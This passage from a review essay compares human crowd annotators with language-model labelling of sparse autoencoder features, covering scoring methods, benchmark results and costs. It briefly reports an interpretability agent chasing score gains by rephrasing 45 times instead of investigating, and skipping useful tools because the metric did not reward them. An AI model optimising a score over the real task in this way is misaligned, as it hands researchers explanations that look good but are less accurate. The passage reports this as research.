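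Players have no financial motive to cheat, but a leaderboard gives them a competitive one. On a site that scores explanations by simulation, players can easily climb the rankings by having a chatbot write their explanations, especially if the same model does the scoring. Neuronpedia's daily limit on new explanations protected its budget, but a limit per account also gives keen players a reason to open a second account. An organiser could avoid this by ranking each player on a fixed number of their explanations, chosen at random, so that extra entries don't improve their rank.

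## Human annotators compared with automated labelling

An annotator who pastes a feature's examples into a chatbot does by hand what automated labelling does for millions of features. Organising a crowd is worthwhile only if people do some part of the labelling better than automated methods.

### How a language model writes an explanation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the method behind Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source labelling program. The program runs 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and records where each feature activates. It then gives Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed after each passage. The prompt asks for a short description of what the passages have in common. One of its worked examples uses the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows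 come home" and "than meets the eye".

The choice of passages affects a model's explanations, as it does a person's. When Llama saw only the top-activating passages for one feature, it described the concept of a buffer. Passages from the feature's whole activation range also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and an explanation that covered these words predicted new activations much better. For a feature about food and leftovers, however, the wider range led Llama to miss the pattern and describe prepositions and articles instead. On average, explanations based on the wider range scored slightly higher.

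Some methods also show the model which words a feature promotes in the output. According to Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a page about one of the site's labelling methods, the prompt began including these words in May 2025. They helped in one EleutherAI example, where Llama identified only function words and punctuation in a feature's passages but revised its explanation based on the promoted words "her", "she" and "herself". In EleutherAI's tests, though, extra information did not improve average scores and often made explanations vaguer.

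The quality of the labels on Neuronpedia varies. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, labelled some features "Legal citations" and "dates and numerical ranges", which would be easy to test. It labelled others "unclear" and "seemingly random tokens in running text". Newer models write fuller labels, but these don't always match. For one feature of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, GPT-5 mini wrote that the feature responds to percentages, especially in finance, while GPT-5 wrote that it responds to calculation problems about fixed-rate securities. Running GPT-OSS 20B on an opinion poll with percentages would help show which explanation is closer.

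Several recent methods try to improve on a single attempt at each label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses explanations that are too broad or leave out some of a feature's meanings. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments, to propose competing explanations and test them with prompts it writes, as a careful player could in Neuronpedia's advanced mode. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that this produces better explanations than a single attempt.

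Other researchers train a model specifically to explain features. Meng and colleagues' system works directly from a feature's direction and, with a small add-on, can also explain features of other language models. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares explanations from another trained model with Neuronpedia's labels. In one of its tests, a language model writes texts based on an explanation, and the researchers check whether those texts activate the feature.

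*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text descriptions of features with a structured language, because ordinary descriptions can be vague and inconsistent and may need people to relabel them. A player of Neuronpedia's game had suggested search patterns for a similar reason. The structured descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, and were shorter and more consistent.

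### Detection and fuzzing

A simulation score is expensive because a model has to guess a number for every token. EleutherAI's researchers replaced these guesses with yes/no questions. Their detection score works as follows:

1. A program selects 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not.
2. A language model reads the explanation and five passages at a time, in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each.
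3. A computer compares the answers with the recorded activations.

Fuzzing also marks certain tokens in each passage. The model has to say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation, and in some passages the marks are in the wrong place. Both scores can be expressed as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct items accepted + share of incorrect items rejected)

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that Llama's explanations had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Guessing would score 0.5 on either test.

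Fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely for the same explanation. One feature activates on verb phrases such as "is needed", and its explanation mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.90 for fuzzing because the model could identify whether the marked words were such verbs. It scored only 0.43 for detection because such verbs also appear in many passages that don't activate the feature.

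Detection can still give a high score to a label that is too broad. In the earlier example of a cat feature, the label "animal" fits all 100 cats and 900 of the 9,900 other images. Its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (1 + 0.91), or about 0.95, although only one in ten animals activates the feature. If all the images without cats showed other animals, the score would drop to 0.5. Researchers have started to include such near misses in their tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 passages that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. In the same study, a Qwen model and a Mistral model judged each other's explanations on articles that neither had used to write them.

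Fuzzing has a different weakness, which is that the position of the marks can give away the answer. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most activating passages were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. If the marks in non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880.

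The language models probably didn't use this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it led to the wrong answer. Chen still recommends reporting the score of the best such rule alongside the model's. Swapping the explanations between features is another useful test. On passages cut at random points, the swap lowered one commercial model's average simulation score from 0.331 to 0.013, so the model had clearly relied on the explanations.

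### People and models as writers

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares machine-written explanations with human-written ones for 100 SAE features. A language model scored both kinds in the same way. The table shows the median scores.

| Writer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
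| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The researchers conclude that explanations from people and the two larger models are similar. This is right for fuzzing and detection, although scores vary so much between features that a real difference of 0.03 could easily be missed. The human explanations did clearly better on simulation, perhaps because it requires the exact tokens and people named them more precisely. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may have closed this gap.

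People did much worse in a later comparison, Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating interpretability with agents*, which studied features of Gemma 2 2B as part of a research programme in autumn 2025. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's explanations for 50 features by hand and judged that 19, or 38%, failed. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 52%. Seven of the failures were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long. One of the long ones used 89 words for what the researchers could say in 14.

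They then built an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, and compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability experts on 27 features. The experts could test their own prompts on Neuronpedia and steer the model.

| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 |

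These gaps are too large to be due to chance. However, the experts were trying to cover weak activations and edge cases, set clear boundaries and mention the feature's effect on the output, rather than to get a high score. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' explanations better by these criteria, and think the scoring model handled the extra detail poorly. For one feature, an expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% for detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The expert's explanation also includes "so far", so a careful reader should have recognised the phrase from either one.

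The agent's behaviour also suggests that the scores reward the wrong things. For one feature, it spent 45 attempts rephrasing its explanation to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. The choice of test may also explain why Marin-Llobet and Ferrando saw a benefit from their agent while Parkhamchuk and Payne did not, since the two teams used different ones.

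In both comparisons, people have no clear advantage when a language model does the scoring. Neither comparison shows which explanations are more useful to people. To find out, an organiser could give human readers an explanation without saying who wrote it and ask them to predict which new passages activate the feature. If the experts' explanations did badly with human readers too, they would be worse explanations, not just harder for a model to apply.

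### People and models as judges

Early work on SAE features, including Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), already used human ratings. More recent studies mostly use them to test whether a machine can do the rating. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, people rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages, on a scale from 1 for "not related" to 4 for a full description. Their average ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two cheaper scores reached only 0.34 and 0.32. Fuzzing is therefore the best of these substitutes for human ratings, but it can still rank individual explanations quite differently than people do.

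Part of the gap may exist because people and models had different tasks. Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave both the same task in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the intruder. The task requires no explanation of the feature, and a computer can mark the answer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

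The two researchers served as the human judges. Over 105 features of a small language model, they found the intruder 64% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.83. Features were mostly somewhat harder for it to interpret than for them, so a project that relied on it alone might discard some features that people can understand. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time and is not a suitable judge.

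On 40 of the features, the two researchers' results correlated at 0.87. Claude's results correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's. This is encouraging, but each researcher answered only three to five questions per feature in this comparison, and both had designed the test. Members of the public might do worse or disagree more.

Some studies now use no human annotators. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate how well the top-activating passages for each of 75 features fit a single theme, without telling them which SAE the feature came from. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74. This doesn't show that people would agree with the models, because both may miss the same pattern or give high ratings based on the same superficial similarity.

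A small human check can show whether machine-written test texts are good enough to use. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write new texts to match each feature's examples, then tested whether the feature activated. When it did not, either the text was a bad match or the feature had missed a good one. Human annotators looked at 62 of these failed texts, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. The check involved only 102 texts, about 20 of them real examples, so the comparison is rough, but it was enough to rule out bad texts as the cause of most failures.

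### Predicting human judgements of image features

For image networks, a program can predict how well people will understand a neuron. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the two-choice task from the earlier study of 767 neurons. They replaced the human participant with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look. For each of the two new images, it calculates

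Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating examples

The probability of choosing correctly is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

where Δ₊ belongs to the image that really activates the neuron and Δ₋ to the other. If the activating image looks much more like the strong examples, p is close to 1. The constant α sets how confident the program is, and the researchers chose it using the human results for 5% of the neurons. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

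These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual neurons. The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor could reach only about 0.82, because each human result is an imprecise estimate from about 30 people. They then tested the program on neurons nobody had judged. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 Mechanical Turk workers to do the task. People did better on the neurons the program rated easy than on those it rated hard, and the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the first result because the researchers made the predictions before collecting the answers, although choosing extreme neurons makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

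The program made it possible to compare more than 70 million neurons and similar units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet was again the easiest to understand, and networks that classify images more accurately tended to be harder to understand.

The automated score depends on earlier human work. DreamSim's developers trained it on people's judgements of which images look alike, and the researchers needed the 2023 human answers to set α and test the result. They add that further improvement may need new answers, because the existing ones are too imprecise to detect it. The score also predicts only whether people will see a pattern, and doesn't produce a label for it.

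### The price of a million features

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

The crowd estimate assumes the same number of examples, checkers and seconds per example as the earlier plan for 10,000 features, and wages of $12 an hour, roughly what Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid. The prices for models cover writing one explanation per feature and judging it 200 times, half by detection and half by fuzzing, compared with 150 judgements by the crowd.

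| Annotator | Writing, per million features | Checking, per million features |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, image features | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Crowd, text features | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, text features | $200 | $12,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text features | $3,400 | $117,000 |

The crowd prices exclude platform fees, and no price includes the organiser's time or the computing needed to collect activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives a cost of $200 for Llama, which is probably too low, because the 40 example passages alone would cost over $400 at the price per token implied by the paper's detection costs. Even so, a crowd would cost about 470 times as much as Llama for text features and 50 times as much as Claude.

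Volunteers would not need wages, but labelling a million text features would still take them 500,000 hours, nearly four times what the seven Zooniverse projects in Sauermann and Franzoni's study together received in their first 180 days. Tests that need many people per feature are even more expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel put the cost of the 2023 study at $12,000 or more for 767 neurons, or about $16 each. At that rate, human answers for all 70 million units would have cost over a billion dollars.

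The price difference almost disappears when a model investigates each feature thoroughly. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. A crowd worker takes about five minutes to read 30 passages and write an explanation, which would cost about $1 at $12 an hour. For a few thousand important features, an organiser can therefore choose between people and agents by quality instead of price.

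Hiring people to check a sample is also affordable. If five people each judged 1,000 randomly chosen explanations on 30 passages, the work would take about 420 hours and cost $5,000. This would estimate the share of bad explanations among a million to within about three percentage points, provided the checkers' combined verdicts are reliable.

### Whether people are still needed

The case for using models instead of a crowd is strongest for writing labels in bulk. Models match people on the usual scores and cost far less, so human writers would have to be much better to justify the expense. Even Deep Reveal's developers suggested that language models could replace its players. The simulation scores and the experts' detailed explanations suggest that people can sometimes improve on automated labels, but not that an average volunteer would do so for most features.

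It is less clear that machines can do all the checking. One argument for keeping people is that an explanation has to make sense to a human reader. Claude's results on the intruder task suggest that a model can judge fairly well which features people will understand, but that task involves no explanation. An 89-word explanation can get a good detection score even if no researcher would want to read it. Boggust and colleagues found in user studies that their structured descriptions help people form an accurate idea of a feature. Such studies need human participants, though not thousands of them.

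People are also needed to find out what an automatic score measures. Paulo and Belrose, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, could trust the machine's judgements only after comparing them with human ones. A comparison from 2024 may not hold for a new model or a new kind of feature, so someone has to repeat it from time to time. However, a crowd shown the passages in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests might never have noticed the flaw that Chen found by examining how the passages were built.

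It is harder to establish whether models share mistakes that people would catch. In Paulo and Belrose's study, Claude's results on the intruder task correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with those of three other large models, but at only 0.83 with the human results. This could mean that the models share blind spots. It could also be because people answered 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100, which makes the human results less precise and lowers their correlation with any other results.

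Individual features provide better examples. Delphi described one feature as responding to short strings of letters, when it actually responded to tokens ending in "u". Models often miss spelling patterns, as GPT-4 did with "shelled", because they process text as tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne also estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are mainly about the model's next word, and that all the automated methods they tried explained these incorrectly. Their agent had tools to discover this but rarely used them, because the scores didn't reward doing so. A better prompt or score might fix this without human annotators.

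The argument that human annotators bring specialist knowledge has the least evidence. The experts in the 27-feature comparison specialised in interpretability, not in the subjects of the features. A bond trader could help decide between the two explanations of the finance feature, but so could a model that tests both on new sentences. Large language models also cover more languages and subjects than most groups of volunteers. Specialists are most likely to be useful for subjects that models handle poorly. An organiser could test this by having specialists and a model label the same features from the specialists' field.

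Recent crowd work has moved towards checking explanations. Players of the Neuronpedia game both wrote and judged them, whereas the raters for *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) only judged them.
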